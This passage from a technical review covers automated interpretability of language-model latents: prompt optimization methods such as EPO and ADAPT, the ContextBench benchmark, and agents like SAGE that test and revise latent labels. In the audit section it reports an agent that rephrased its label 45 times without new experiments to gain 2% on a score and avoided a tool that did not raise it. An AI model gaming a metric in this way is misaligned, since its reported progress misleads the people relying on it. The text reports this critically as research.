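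### Evolutionary Prompt Optimization

Thompson and colleagues extended GCG so that it also favors readable text. Their method, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), subtracts a penalty for improbable text from the activation. In the notation of the formal search problem, with $a(q)$ for the activation and $F(q)$ for the average cross-entropy per token, the objective is

$$L_\lambda(q) = a(q) - \lambda F(q).$$

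The weight $\lambda$ replaces the fixed limit $\tau$ on cross-entropy. The right weight differs from one unit to the next, and researchers can't know it in advance. EPO therefore runs several weights at once:

1. Start with eight random prompts of 12 tokens, and set eight values of $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 10.
2. For each prompt, compute the gradient of the whole objective, including the penalty, and list the 512 most promising tokens at each position.
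3. Make 32 variants of each prompt, each with one token replaced from the list.
4. Run the model on all 256 variants. For each $\lambda$, keep the variant with the highest $L_\lambda$, even if the same variant wins for several weights.
5. Every 30 rounds, choose a $\lambda$ at random, keep only the prompt that scores best with it, and rebuild the other seven from that one.

The fifth step is meant to help the search escape dead ends. A full run of 300 rounds took about 200 seconds on one GPU. With a single prompt and $\lambda$ = 0, the method is the same as GCG.

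The result is a frontier, a set of prompts in which none can gain activation without losing fluency. Thompson and colleagues list eight prompts for one neuron in layer 2 of Pythia 12B. Applying the objective to those eight with three different weights picks out these:

| $\lambda$ | Prompt with the highest $L_\lambda$ | Activation | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | "HRC) and other discoursing members held a meeting" | −0.05 | 3.7 |
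| 1 | "HRC) and other discoursing organizationsPosted In" | 4.71 | 6.3 |
| 0.1 | "OPLE COURT) st Additional Attours shinelicense Copyright Sent" | 6.71 | 12.0 |

For comparison, 12-token passages from the Pile, a large corpus often used for training, have a mean cross-entropy of 3.7 with a standard deviation of 1.1. Thompson and colleagues therefore treat prompts with a cross-entropy below about 6 as plausible text. The first prompt is plausible but doesn't activate the neuron, and the third is far from anything a person would write.

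One neuron studied closely, in layer 10, responds to phrases that introduce examples. The search found that it also responds to "ejemplo", to misspellings such as "exmaple", and to combinations such as "ie example, if", which would rarely appear in a corpus. At a cross-entropy of 4, the optimized prompts reached activations 1 to 1.5 units above the highest activation among 500 million corpus tokens. But 60 runs from different random starts ended with maximum activations from 2.4 to 10.2, so a single failed run is weak evidence about what a unit can respond to.

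Optimization's advantage over searching a corpus was smaller for random directions in the model's activation space. When Thompson and colleagues allowed any text, EPO produced the strongest activations. When they required a cross-entropy below 6, a scan of 100 million corpus tokens found slightly stronger ones. In that comparison, EPO's advantage came mostly from text that people don't write. They didn't test dictionary latents, though they recommended doing so.

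### ContextBench

Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) built *ContextBench*, a benchmark that includes 205 latents from dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They sorted the latents by three properties that might make a search harder. Density is the share of tokens on which the latent is active. Vocabulary diversity is the range of tokens that activate it, from a single word to many related ones. Locality is whether it fires on single tokens or across whole passages, as a latent for French text would. Each property has three levels, and each of the 27 combinations contains at least two latents. They picked interesting latents by hand and left out any active on more than 2% or fewer than 0.001% of tokens, so the results don't describe a typical latent in either dictionary.

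They also added two variants of EPO that use a second language model to make larger changes than single swaps allow. In EPO-Assist, GPT-4o rewrites the current prompts every 50 rounds to make them more natural, and the search continues from the new versions. In EPO-Inpainting, every 15 rounds, the program keeps the quarter of the tokens with the highest activation and a random quarter of the rest. LLaDA, a model that can fill gaps in the middle of a text, then rewrites the remaining tokens.

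Graham and colleagues compared all the methods with the corpus passages that activate each latent most. They counted only texts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9, because very low values usually mean repetition. They report detailed results for the 102 Gemma latents:

| Method | Latents on which it beat the strongest corpus text | Average activation, relative to the corpus maximum |
|---|---|---|
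| EPO-Inpainting | 97% | 3.8 |
| EPO-Assist | 95% | 3.6 |
| EPO | 95–96% | 3.1 |
| GCG | 69% | 2.1 |
| GPT-4o, given the label and the corpus examples | 17% | 0.45 |

The win rates are more trustworthy than the averages. Scores are divided by the corpus maximum, so no corpus text should score above 1, but one scored 35.4 and another 11.2. The recorded maximum must therefore be wrong for at least two latents. This error changes the average but not the win rate, because it scales both scores in a comparison equally.

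The two variants improved on plain EPO only modestly. EPO-Inpainting reached a higher activation than plain EPO on 60% of latents, with a 95% interval from 50.5% to 69.6%. EPO-Assist did so on 57%, with an interval that included 50%. The gap between all three methods and GPT-4o was much larger, which supports the finding that text written from labels rarely activates latents strongly. Giving GPT-4o the corpus examples as well as the label didn't close the gap.

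The fluency limit is loose. A cross-entropy of 9 corresponds to giving each token a probability of about one in 8,000, compared with one in 400 at Thompson and colleagues' cutoff of 6. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different models and text lengths, but it still means that many of the winning texts would not read as human-written. Cross-entropy generally tracks human judgment, and Graham and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 between negative cross-entropy and people's fluency ratings.

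Two of their latents show what such a search can add to a label. The corpus examples for one suggested that it fires mostly on recent celebrities, but optimized texts that named famous people from the past activated it more strongly. If the label says "recent celebrities", those activations are off-label. The other latent had a misleading description on Neuronpedia, and the texts GPT-4o wrote to match that description activated it weakly. The optimized texts showed that it fires mainly on the number "1".

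### ADAPT

Cardoso and colleagues designed their method, ADAPT, after studying why GCG fails on latents. In one experiment with 50 latents, they generated candidates from GCG's shortlist and checked which ones raised the activation. Improvements were almost as common near the bottom of the gradient ranking as near the top, although the largest ones were concentrated at the top. Many useful tokens, mostly punctuation and formatting, also ranked too low. When they ran GCG several times from the same prompt in a second experiment, the final activations typically varied by 0.2 of the strongest corpus activation, because GCG picks candidates at random. Starting from a prompt written by the model beat starting from random tokens in 62% of comparisons.

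ADAPT addresses these problems in four ways.

ADAPT begins with a beam search, which uses no gradients. The search starts from thousands of single tokens and extends each sequence with tokens to which the language model assigns high probability, keeping the 30 best sequences at every step. It also inserts tokens in the middle of sequences. ADAPT measures activation at the last token, so if the search added tokens only at the end, it would just repeat the same word for a latent that fires on one word.

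The main search then alternates at random between making the gradient-guided swap from GCG and replacing a token with one that the model predicts at that position. The second kind of edit can find useful tokens that the gradient ranking missed.

ADAPT also keeps its ten prompts in three groups from separate beam searches. Each group has two guaranteed places, and the remaining places go to the candidates that improve most on their own group's best result. Without this rule, one good prompt and its near-copies could quickly crowd out the others. The groups can also reveal that a latent responds to several unrelated things, since each may find a different one.

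The fluency penalty starts near zero and rises during the search. Its weight in round $t$ is

$$\lambda_t = \frac{\lambda_{\max}}{1 + e^{-s(t - t_{\text{mid}})}},$$

where $t_{\text{mid}}$ is the round in which the weight reaches half its maximum and $s$ sets how sharply it rises. The search can therefore pass through unreadable text early on, when a strict penalty would block it. The penalty can also apply only to the part of the cross-entropy above a chosen threshold.

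Cardoso and colleagues tested ADAPT on 486 latents from six layers of a Gemma 2 2B dictionary with about 16,000 latents. They sampled these from the first 1,000 latents in each layer using computed versions of the three properties in ContextBench, which makes the set less hand-picked. They compared each prompt with the corpus examples listed on Neuronpedia. The activation ratio is the prompt's activation divided by that of the strongest example. The rank is the prompt's position among the top 15 examples, from 1 if it activates the latent more than all of them to 16 if it activates the latent more than none of them.

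ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG on 70.4% of the latents, EPO on 78.6%, and plain beam search on 84.0%. GCG did relatively well on early layers and beam search on the last ones, and each succeeded on many latents where the other failed. Some latents on which a single method fails can therefore probably be activated by text that the method didn't find.

GCG beat EPO on 63% of these latents, whereas in ContextBench EPO beat GCG on 92%. The two comparisons measured different things. In ContextBench, Graham and colleagues discarded texts with a cross-entropy above 9, which excluded most of GCG's output. Cardoso and colleagues ignored fluency when they scored activation, and their GCG optimized six prompts independently while EPO optimized fluent variations of similar prompts. Their comparison is more relevant to whether any text can activate a latent, and ContextBench's is more relevant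 if the text also has to be readable.

### Training a model to write activating text

All these methods start from scratch for each latent. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, instead trained a copy of the model under study, Qwen3.6-27B, to write activating text when given a direction. They first trained it on pairs of directions and matching corpus text, then used reinforcement learning, where the reward was the highest cosine similarity between the direction and the original model's activation vectors on the generated text.

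Once trained, the model is much faster than a search. The GCG and EPO implementations in the study took 82 and 280 times as much GPU time per target as the model took to generate 64 texts, not counting training. The model's text is also fluent. For directions taken from real passages, its output was slightly more probable under an independent language model than the passages were. This suggests that the trade-off between activation and fluency is partly due to the limits of token-by-token search.

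For latents the model hadn't encountered in training, a batch of eight texts activated the target 89% of the time, and exceeded its highest corpus activation for 30% of latents. The method never activated 6.5% of the latents. The 30% is far below EPO's roughly 95% in ContextBench, but the two studies used different models and latents, and Graham and colleagues hand-picked the ContextBench latents.

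An explainer that worked from the generated texts described latents worse than one that worked from corpus passages. De Schamphelaere and colleagues note that the generated texts are less varied, which may be part of the reason. Texts that strongly activate a latent may cover only a small part of what it responds to.

### The objective leaves out the label

The objectives above include a term for activation and usually one for fluency, but none includes the label. An optimized text is therefore only a candidate counterexample until a judge decides that it doesn't fit the label.

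Text optimized to activate a latent will often fit the latent's label, because maximizing activation tends to produce the same kind of text that the explainer used to write the label. For example, maximizing the Arabic latent that Bricken and colleagues studied would probably produce Arabic and miss the non-Arabic text that activates the latent more weakly. Maximizing activation is a good way to test for labels that are wrong even at the highest activations, like Neuronpedia's description of the latent that fires on "1", but a poor way to find labels that are too narrow.

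A more direct search would include disagreement with the label in the objective:

$$L(q) = a(q) - \lambda F(q) - \mu J_E(q).$$

Here $J_E(q)$ is the probability, according to a judge, that the text fits label $E$, and $\mu$ sets how heavily the search penalizes that probability. Suppose a latent labeled "the word stop" has a value of 10 on "don't stop" and 4 on "don't quit", the judge gives them probabilities of 1 and 0.05, and the two texts are equally fluent. With $\mu$ = 0, the search ranks "don't stop" higher. With $\mu$ = 8, the scores are 10 − 8 = 2 and 4 − 0.4 = 3.6, so it ranks "don't quit" higher, which activates the latent without fitting its label.

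No published method appears to search for counterexamples by passing gradients through a language model that judges whether a text fits the label, although the parts exist. *Automated Feature Labeling with Token-Space Gradient Descent* (2025) uses a language model to predict activations from a label, then adjusts the label's tokens by gradient descent to make the predictions more accurate, while the texts stay fixed. A search for counterexamples would instead keep the label fixed and change the text. Gradients could flow through the judge if it splits text into the same tokens as the model under study, a condition that Thompson and colleagues give for using a separate model to measure fluency.

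The judge could score every candidate without using gradients. At EPO's settings, that means 256 judgments in each of 300 rounds, or 76,800 per latent, which is a lot for a capable model. The search would also push towards texts on which the judge is wrong, since a mistaken "doesn't fit" raises the score as much as a correct one. A second judge not used in the search would have to check the results.

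Some existing methods come close to optimizing text to find counterexamples to a label. When Thompson and colleagues searched for prompts that make a model predict the word "dog", they rejected any prompt that contained it, because otherwise the search often repeated the word. The search then produced prompts with "canine" instead. If a latent's label is a single word, such as "stop", a researcher could ban that word in the same way and see what still activates the latent. But a list of banned words can't exclude all text about a topic, such as legal disputes. Ma and colleagues try to falsify labels, but they use existing sentences and don't optimize text.

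The closest study, by Li and colleagues, limits how far the text can change. They take a short text on which a latent is inactive and an unrelated text that activates it. They then use a gradient-guided search to replace or add one token in the first text so that the latent switches on. The one-token limit is a proxy for keeping the meaning unchanged, and the search never uses the label. In their main results, for Gemma 2 9B, they could manipulate more than 60% of the selected latents. The figure rose to about 90% for switching off active latents, and these cases are candidates for silent matches. They could not switch on the latents with the lowest values on the original text, and suspect that many of those never activate on any text.

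Changing one token can make a latent's label apply to a text. If the label is "mentions of bridges" and the new token is "bridge", the activation fits the label, even though the rest of the text is about business. We can't tell from edit distance which manipulated latents had wrong labels, so this method also needs a judge.

### Whether gibberish counts

A judge has trouble deciding whether a string of fragments fits a label, but some disfluent text is easy to classify. "Exmaple" is an improbable sequence of tokens, but anyone would recognize it as "example", so it fits a label about that word. When the text has no clear meaning, the sensible choice is to leave it undecided, as with any text that the label doesn't clearly include or exclude.

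Researchers disagree on how much fluency matters. Graham and colleagues want fluent text because it is more likely to occur when people use the model and to reveal a pattern that holds elsewhere. But they think the shortcuts a gradient search finds can also be informative. If a latent whose label describes a concept responds strongly to a particular word or symbol in otherwise senseless text, that may show what the latent detects. They filtered outputs with the cross-entropy limit, then inspected them by hand to separate informative shortcuts from artifacts.

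Cardoso and colleagues are more skeptical of the penalty. They added one to GCG, with weights from 0.3 to 9, and found that larger weights led to lower activations. Three raters, one of them an author, then scored prompts for 60 latents from 1 (no discernible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matches the corpus examples). GCG's prompts scored higher when they activated the latent more strongly, with a correlation of 0.645, and a penalty with a weight of 1 did not noticeably improve the ratings. ADAPT's prompts scored significantly higher than GCG's, with or without the penalty.

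That is evidence that strong activations usually come from the pattern people already associate with the latent, even in gibberish. It is less informative about counterexamples, because the raters saw the authors' explanation of each latent and its strongest corpus examples, and the top rating required a match with those examples. A prompt that activated the latent for a new reason could easily get a 1. A search for off-label activations in these data would start with the prompts that have a high activation and a low rating.

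Because latent directions overlap, some gibberish may activate a latent by combining many tokens that each push the activation vector slightly in the right direction. Cardoso and colleagues expect this kind of interference mainly at lower activations. Li and colleagues' results also suggest that optimized changes affect latents differently from ordinary ones. They had GPT-4.1 mini write 50 versions of each text, each with one word replaced by a synonym. None of these switched off the strongly active latents, whereas the optimized replacements often did. The synonyms also failed to switch on any latent, but this is weak evidence because the optimized search had also failed to activate the same kind of low-valued latents.

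A researcher can often turn a disfluent candidate into better evidence. Thompson and colleagues measure how much each token contributes by trying 32 substitutes at its position and recording how far the activation falls. If almost all of the activation depends on the token "1", the researcher can write ordinary sentences with and without that number and run the model on them. If the latent fires on the sentences that contain the number, the finding no longer depends on gibberish, and a judge can compare those sentences with the label. If the activation disappears without the surrounding fragments, the candidate shows only that some unusual combination of tokens can activate the latent. Whether such inputs should count against a label depends on what the label is for.

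## Agents that test a label and rewrite it

A counterexample gives researchers a reason to rewrite the label. In the standard pipeline, the explainer writes a label once, from a fixed set of passages, and gets no information about how the latent responds to other text. In several newer systems, a language model proposes a label, writes text to test it, and receives the latent's values on that text. It then revises the label and repeats the process. Researchers call such a system an agent because the model chooses the next experiment.

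In its 2023 work on GPT-2 XL, OpenAI asked GPT-4 to think of possible counterexamples to a neuron's label, measured the neuron's activation on them and revised the label based on the results. OpenAI reported that this raised scores, though its summary of the work gives no figure for the gain. The researchers already knew that many labels were too broad. The higher scores are little evidence that revision fixed this problem, because text that matches a label but doesn't activate the neuron barely affects OpenAI's score, as Huang and colleagues showed.

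The first agent to run its own experiments in this way worked on image models. Atkinson and Feucht describe MAIA, a 2024 system in which GPT-4V can look up the images that most activate a neuron, generate new images from a text prompt, edit existing ones and record the results for later steps. Text is easier because the same model can write both the label and the test.

### Four roles and four outcomes

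*SAGE* applies the cycle to dictionary latents and divides the work among four roles, all played by GPT-5:

1. The explainer reads the ten passages that activate the latent most, with their activation values, and writes four hypotheses about what the latent responds to. The instructions ask for at least one hypothesis about what does not activate it.
2. The designer writes a short text to test each hypothesis.
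3. A program runs the text through the language model and its dictionary, and the analyzer interprets the activations.
4. The reviewer compares the activations with what the hypothesis predicted and chooses one of four outcomes.

| Outcome | When the reviewer chooses it | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | The text activates the latent strongly, as predicted | The hypothesis goes into the final label |
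| Reject | Repeated tests produce little activation or contradict the prediction | The system drops the hypothesis |
| Refine | The activations match the prediction in part | The system rewrites the hypothesis and writes a new test |
| Refute | The activations contradict the prediction | The system keeps the hypothesis and writes a different test to find out why |

"Refute" is a confusing name for an outcome in which the hypothesis is kept, but the outcome is useful because a test can fail through a fault in the text. For example, if the activating word comes at the start of a sentence, the latent may stay inactive even though the hypothesis is right. Trying a second text helps to tell whether the test or the hypothesis was at fault.

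The cycle ends when the system has accepted or rejected every hypothesis or has run out of turns. The reviewer then checks that each hypothesis has had at least two or three tests, and can order more tests in up to three rounds. It then combines the accepted hypotheses into one label. If several of these are unrelated, the label has several parts, which suits a latent that responds to unrelated things.

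### Results on 120 latents

The researchers tested *SAGE* on ten random latents from each of four layers in three models. They compared its labels with labels from Neuronpedia's pipeline, which also used GPT-5 and started from the same passages.

The table below compares Neuronpedia's labels with the agent's on two scores. Generative accuracy is the share of sentences written from the label that push the latent above half of its highest value in the ten original passages. Predictive accuracy is the average simulation score on passages that the explainer was not given, drawn from the high, medium and low parts of the latent's range. Each cell gives Neuronpedia's score first, then the agent's.

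| Model and layer | Generative accuracy | Predictive accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20b, layer 3 | 0.26 → 0.59 | 0.62 → 0.80 |
| GPT-OSS-20b, layer 7 | 0.57 → 0.77 | 0.60 → 0.71 |
| GPT-OSS-20b, layer 11 | 0.30 → 0.52 | 0.67 → 0.71 |
| GPT-OSS-20b, layer 23 | 0.12 → 0.67 | 0.52 → 0.68 |
| Qwen3-4b, layer 3 | 0.22 → 0.54 | 0.68 → 0.72 |
| Qwen3-4b, layer 7 | 0.25 → 0.54 | 0.64 → 0.66 |
| Qwen3-4b, layer 11 | 0.12 → 0.23 | 0.65 → 0.65 |
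| Qwen3-4b, layer 23 | 0.09 → 0.28 | 0.65 → 0.67 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 3 | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.68 → 0.83 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 7 | 0.30 → 0.80 | 0.65 → 0.70 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 11 | 0.36 → 0.56 | 0.70 → 0.74 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 23 | 0.28 → 0.56 | 0.64 → 0.67 |

Generative accuracy rose in every row, from an average of 0.30 to 0.59. At layer 23 it rose from 0.12 to 0.67 on GPT-OSS-20b but only from 0.09 to 0.28 on Qwen3-4b, so most text written from the revised Qwen labels still failed to activate the latent strongly. With ten latents per layer, a single label that goes from complete failure to complete success adds 0.1 to that layer's average, which is about the gain at layer 11 of Qwen3-4b.

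Predictive accuracy rose much less, from an average of 0.64 to 0.71, and in eight of the 12 rows it rose by 0.05 or less. The gains probably differ because the agent tends to replace a topic with the exact words that activate the latent. Neuronpedia's label for one GPT-OSS latent is about land-based contexts such as habitats and animals, while the agent's label names the word "terrestrial" and fragments of it. Someone writing from the agent's label will use the word, and the latent will fire. A scorer predicting activations on existing passages gains less, because most of the strongly activating passages already contained the word and a scorer with the broader label could pick it out.

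### "Can't" and the lock on the door

Neuronpedia labeled one latent in a Qwen3-4b transcoder as English negative contractions that use "n't". *SAGE* tested it on a sentence with "won't" and another with "don't", and the latent did not activate on either, although both fit the label. It did activate on "can't". The final label describes the "'t" that follows "can" and notes that the activations are moderate and occasionally occur on other text.

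The original label was too broad, but the mistake is understandable. If the strongest passages all contain "can't", then "negative contractions" fits them as well as "can't" does, and more passages of the same kind would not separate the two labels. If "can't" makes up a fifth of the "n't" contractions in some corpus, the broad label has a precision of at most 0.2 there. The two test sentences were enough to show that the label was too broad.

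The agent ran a different kind of test on a latent in Gemma 2 2B. The latent's Neuronpedia label is about multithreading, which means running several strands of a program at once, and especially about locks, which stop two strands from changing the same data at the same time. The agent found that the latent fired on locking code in Python, C++ and Java but not on the sentence "He turned the lock on the door".

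The latent's inactivity on that sentence is consistent with Neuronpedia's label, which doesn't cover door locks. If the latent had fired, the sentence would have been an off-label activation. The sentence does match the label "the word lock", so the test ruled out that rival explanation of the same passages. Whether an inactive latent counts for or against a label depends on which label the text was meant to test.

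The revised label adds that "lock", "unlock" and "Sherlock" have no effect in natural language. The door sentence supports only part of that claim, because an English sentence about a program waiting for a lock is also natural language. Neuronpedia's label covers such a sentence, since it includes "mentions" of synchronization. One more test sentence would show whether the latent fires there. If it does, the revision has introduced an error that the original label didn't have.

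### Which error each test can find

Two kinds of test text and two possible results give four cases:

| | Latent active | Latent inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Text written to fit the label | Agrees with the label | Silent match |
| Text written to fall outside the label | Off-label activation | Agrees with the label |

An agent that writes only text to fit its label can discover that the label is too broad, but not that it is too narrow. *SAGE* asks for negative controls, which are texts that should not activate the latent, both among the first hypotheses and in the final review. But it accepts a hypothesis when text written to fit it activates the latent strongly. Generative accuracy also fails to detect labels that are too narrow, so a label that names only one of a latent's five triggers can score 1.

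Most text that doesn't fit a label leaves the latent inactive whether or not the label is right, so the agent has to guess where the latent might fire unexpectedly, and its guesses usually stay close to the label. For the latent that fires on Socrates and on Los Angeles, an agent that starts with the label "Socrates" might try Plato, Athens and philosophy in general. The latent could stay inactive on all of these, and the results would give the agent no reason to try a city in California.

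The corpus record already contains the passages about Los Angeles, so it is a better place to find this error, but *SAGE* takes only its ten strongest passages.

### Ranking rival labels

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, test for both errors at every step. For each hypothesis, their FeatureExplainer agent writes 12 texts that should activate the latent and 12 matched controls that should not. Researchers have also used this two-sided design on latents said to represent reasoning. The agent scores each hypothesis on seven measures, including detection, fuzzing, a language model's rating and the difference in activation between the two sets of texts. It ranks the hypotheses on each measure and averages the ranks. It then proposes revisions based on the measures on which the best hypotheses did worst. Poor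 detection, for example, suggests that the label is too broad.

The agent stops when the top label is unchanged from the previous round, its average rank has improved by less than 0.5, and new controls have revealed no further counterexamples. If two labels with different meanings both have good support, the agent reports both and flags the latent as responding to several things.

The headline result compares the original one-shot label with the revisions and asks how often a revision ranks first:

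| Model that wrote the labels | Latents | A revised label ranks first | The original ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1,600 | 63.5% | 36.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 300 | 79.2% | 20.8% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60 | 83.3% | 16.7% |

The comparison favors the revisions because there are four of them and one original, though Marin-Llobet and Ferrando read the results as a consistent improvement. If all five labels were equally good, a revision would rank first 80% of the time by chance, which is almost exactly what happened with Gemini and Claude. The wins were also spread nearly evenly, with Claude's original label and its four revisions each ranking first for 17% to 23% of latents. With GPT-4o mini, the original won more often than chance would predict, so a typical revision by that model was probably worse than the label it replaced. A fairer test would compare the original with the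 single label the agent finally chose, on text not used to write or test either one.

Individual cases are more convincing. One latent was first labeled as expressions of knowledge and understanding in technology and troubleshooting. The text that activated it was informal French, and all four revised labels mentioned this. Text written to match the first label didn't activate the latent any more than the control text did.

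The same case also shows how noisy a test with 12 texts on each side can be. Two of the revisions were nearly the same sentence, both about informal French in discussions of technology and troubleshooting. The texts that should activate the latent averaged 2.24 standard deviations above the controls for one revision and 0.72 below for the other. Most of that gap must come from the particular texts that the agent wrote. All four revisions also kept the first label's reference to technology. Testing the latent on informal French about cooking would show whether that reference belongs in the label.

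Agents cost much more than one-shot labels. With GPT-4o mini, the FeatureExplainer loop took 13 model calls and about 17,000 tokens per latent and cost $0.006, 34 times the cost of a one-shot label. A million latents would cost about $6,000. Two other systems work on parts of a label separately, which could keep each revision small. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses several agents to split a neuron's label into components and refine each one against real activations, and Ma and colleagues revise their component labels by tree search.

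### Training an explainer on activations

He and colleagues build the feedback into the explainer's training instead of running an agent on every latent. Their explainer, SAEExplainer, is an instruction-tuned version of the model under study and works without any passages. The researchers insert the latent's direction into the explainer's activations after the second layer, at a placeholder in the prompt, and the explainer writes a label for what that direction represents.

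The explainer first learns to reproduce Neuronpedia's labels for thousands of latents. It then writes six candidate labels for each of several thousand new latents, and another model writes four texts from each candidate. A candidate's score is the highest activation that any of its texts produces. The researchers pair the best candidate with the highest-scoring one that scored at least 15% lower, and train the explainer to prefer the better label. They choose a high-scoring alternative because the explainer learns more from a label that nearly works than from one that is obviously wrong. The improved explainer then writes new candidates and the process repeats.

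The explainer was tested on 300 latents per layer that were not in its training data. Depending on the model and layer, 27% to 58% of the texts written from its labels activated the latent above half its maximum. At all six layers, this share was higher than for the best labels on Neuronpedia, which came from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. At layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, it was 58% for the explainer's labels, about 54% for GPT-5's labels and 34% for Neuronpedia's default ones.

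The reward depends only on text written to fit the label. It can therefore be lower when matching text fails to activate the latent, but it can't be lowered by activations on text the label doesn't cover. Suppose a latent reaches 10 on "don't stop", 9 on "won't stop" and 4 on "don't quit". The label "the phrase 'don't stop'" gets the full reward of 10. A label that covers all three phrases can't get more, and it gets less if none of its four texts uses the first phrase. Training therefore favors the narrow label, even though the latent also responds to the other two phrases.

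An experiment by He and colleagues supports the same conclusion. When they raised the number of candidates per latent from two to ten, text written from the final labels activated the latents more reliably, but the labels became worse at describing the latents' effect on the model's output. They measured this by whether a judge could use the label to recognize text that the model produced with the latent amplified. They conclude that selecting for maximum activation narrows what a label covers, and they chose six candidates as a compromise.

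One of the reported successes has the same ambiguity. For a Llama latent, GPT-5's label was "third-person singular present-tense verbs ending in '-s'", and text written from it scored zero. The trained explainer's label was about film titles containing the word "Hates". A sentence with three such titles reached 12.4, more than four times the highest value recorded for that latent. The new label is clearly closer to what activates the latent, but the reward would have been the same if the latent also responded to song titles, or to "Hates" in any headline.

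Narrower labels do help people browse a dictionary, because fewer latents share the same vague label. He et al. measured how often latents with very different directions had very similar labels. Among the most distant pairs, 15.9% did under Neuronpedia's default labels and 3.7% did under their own. The drop doesn't show that the more distinctive labels are right.

### An audit of 50 labels

Before building an agent to improve labels, Parkhamchuk and Payne checked ordinary ones by hand. In a post on the forum LessWrong, they describe checking the labels of the first 50 latents in a Gemma Scope dictionary for layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B. EleutherAI's delphi software had produced these labels, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the explainer. To pass, a label had to account for most of the latent's activations, stay within two short sentences, withstand attempts to disprove it, have a clear scope, and mention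 any clear effect on the model's output.

Nineteen of the 50 labels failed:

| Reason for failure | Labels |
|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 |
| Described the input when the latent is better described by its effect on the output | 7 |
| Unclear or too long | 3 |
| Factually wrong | 2 |

Of the 50 labels, 19 (38%) failed the audit, but a search for counterexamples would clearly expose the problem in at most nine of them. Such a search can miss a wordy label, because a wordy label can have perfect precision and recall. For instance, one label used 89 words to list particular days and times where 14 words about dates in event announcements would have been enough. The sample is also small and comes from one layer, and the result is compatible with a true failure rate of about 26% to 52%.

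One agent could write four kinds of test. Positive tests should activate the latent, negative tests should not, contrastive pairs differ only in the element that the label describes, and break tests are adversarial attempts to falsify the label. Unlike *SAGE*, the agent could also sample passages from different levels of activation. For one latent whose strongest passages mentioned video, the agent wrote sentences about music videos, but the latent stayed inactive because it turned out to respond to recorded evidence.

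On 27 latents scored by all methods, the agent's labels did no better than the ones it was meant to improve:

| Who wrote the label | Detection | Fuzzing | Average with a third, embedding-based score |
|---|---|---|---|
| delphi, one attempt | 85.1% | 78.8% | 83.8% |
| The agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 81.6% |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 67.6% |

The human experts were interpretability researchers who could write their own prompts and amplify the latent to see its effect. Their poor scores are surprising, because in OpenAI's earlier work people had written better labels than GPT-4 did. For one latent, the label "the phrase 'so far'" scored 97.5% on detection, while a human label that also covered "thus far" and "to date" scored 59%. If the latent does respond to those other phrases, the human label is more complete and would score at least as well if the scorer applied it correctly. Parkhamchuk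 and Payne think that the added qualifications confuse the scorer. They also consider it possible that some latents have no clean description, but call their evidence for this weak.

The agent's behavior supports the idea that the score was at least sometimes at fault. In several runs, the agent reached a correct label, kept refining it and ended with a worse one. On one latent, it ran five rounds of tests on four theories, then rephrased its label 45 times in a row without running another experiment, gaining 2% on the score. It seldom used its tool for amplifying latents, because describing a latent's effect on the output didn't raise the score. A simple script that tried several labeling strategies and kept the highest-scoring result beat both delphi and the agent.

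This agent costs $0.39 to $1.70 per latent, so running it on a million latents would cost at least $390,000. It is better suited to latents that someone already has a reason to study.

### Fitting the label to the counterexamples

Each revision makes a label agree with the counterexamples found so far. The revised label may describe the latent's actual pattern, or it may fit only the examples used to test it, which is called overfitting.

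A label that *SAGE* wrote for a Qwen3-4b latent may list the results of the agent's trials without giving the pattern behind them. Part of it covers the lowercase word "amnesty" but excludes "Amnesty International". The rest covers "Darmstadt", "Armstrong" and "hamstring", and excludes plurals, other German cities and lookalikes such as "Amsterdam" and "hamster". Every item may be correct, since the agent measured the latent's activations. But a reader can't tell from the label whether the latent would fire on "Comstock", which shares the letters "mst" with "Darmstadt", "Armstrong" and "hamstring". If it does, the label has missed the pattern.

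An invented example shows how a test could detect this. A latent fires on "stop" after any negation, and an agent has tried five phrases. "Don't stop" and "won't stop" activated the latent, while "bus stop", "stop sign" and "please stop" did not. Three labels fit all five results. To compare them, a researcher has a writer produce ten new texts from each label, and also takes ten random activating passages that the agent had not seen. Four of those passages contain "never stop" or "can't stop".

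| Label after revision | Phrases already tried | New texts that activate the latent | Set-aside activating passages that fit the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Stop", except in "bus stop", "stop sign" and "please stop" | 5/5 | 2/10 | 10/10 |
| "Stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 5/5 | 10/10 | 6/10 |
| "Stop" after a negation | 5/5 | 10/10 | 10/10 |

The first label lists the silent matches as exceptions. New text will reveal this flaw, because a writer working from the label will produce "stop the car" or "a short stop". The second label lists the activating phrases, and only passages from the corpus can reveal that flaw, because everything written from the label contains "don't" or "won't". The held-out test therefore needs both new text and corpus passages, and the researcher has to set the passages aside before the agent begins.

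The model that writes the tests should be given only the final label. If it is also given the history of the agent's experiments, it may reuse phrases that worked in them. It should preferably be a different model from the one that wrote the label, because a model that interprets its own wording in an unusual way will write tests that fit that interpretation. *SAGE* used GPT-5 for every role, including writing the tests.

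Rival labels are another source of fresh text. In the evaluation of MAIA that Atkinson and Feucht describe, a model wrote 14 image prompts from each of three labels for the same neuron, one from MAIA, one from a simpler method and one from a person. For each label, a separate GPT-4 instance then chose the seven prompts out of all 42 that should activate the neuron most and the seven that should activate it least. This tested each label against prompts written from the other two labels as well as its own. If an image from a rival label's prompt activates the neuron when the label being tested implies it shouldn't, the image is an off-label activation that the label's author may never have thought to look for.

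Choosing the highest-scoring rephrasing of a label can produce an apparent gain even when the meaning hasn't changed. Suppose a scorer is right 75% of the time with any of 45 rephrasings, and each rephrasing is tested on its own 100 passages. The scores will have a standard error of about 4 points, and the best will typically be about 84%. Testing them all on the same passages reduces the variation but doesn't remove it. A gain of 2% after 45 attempts is therefore no evidence of a better label. Scoring the winner on new passages would show how much of the gain was luck.

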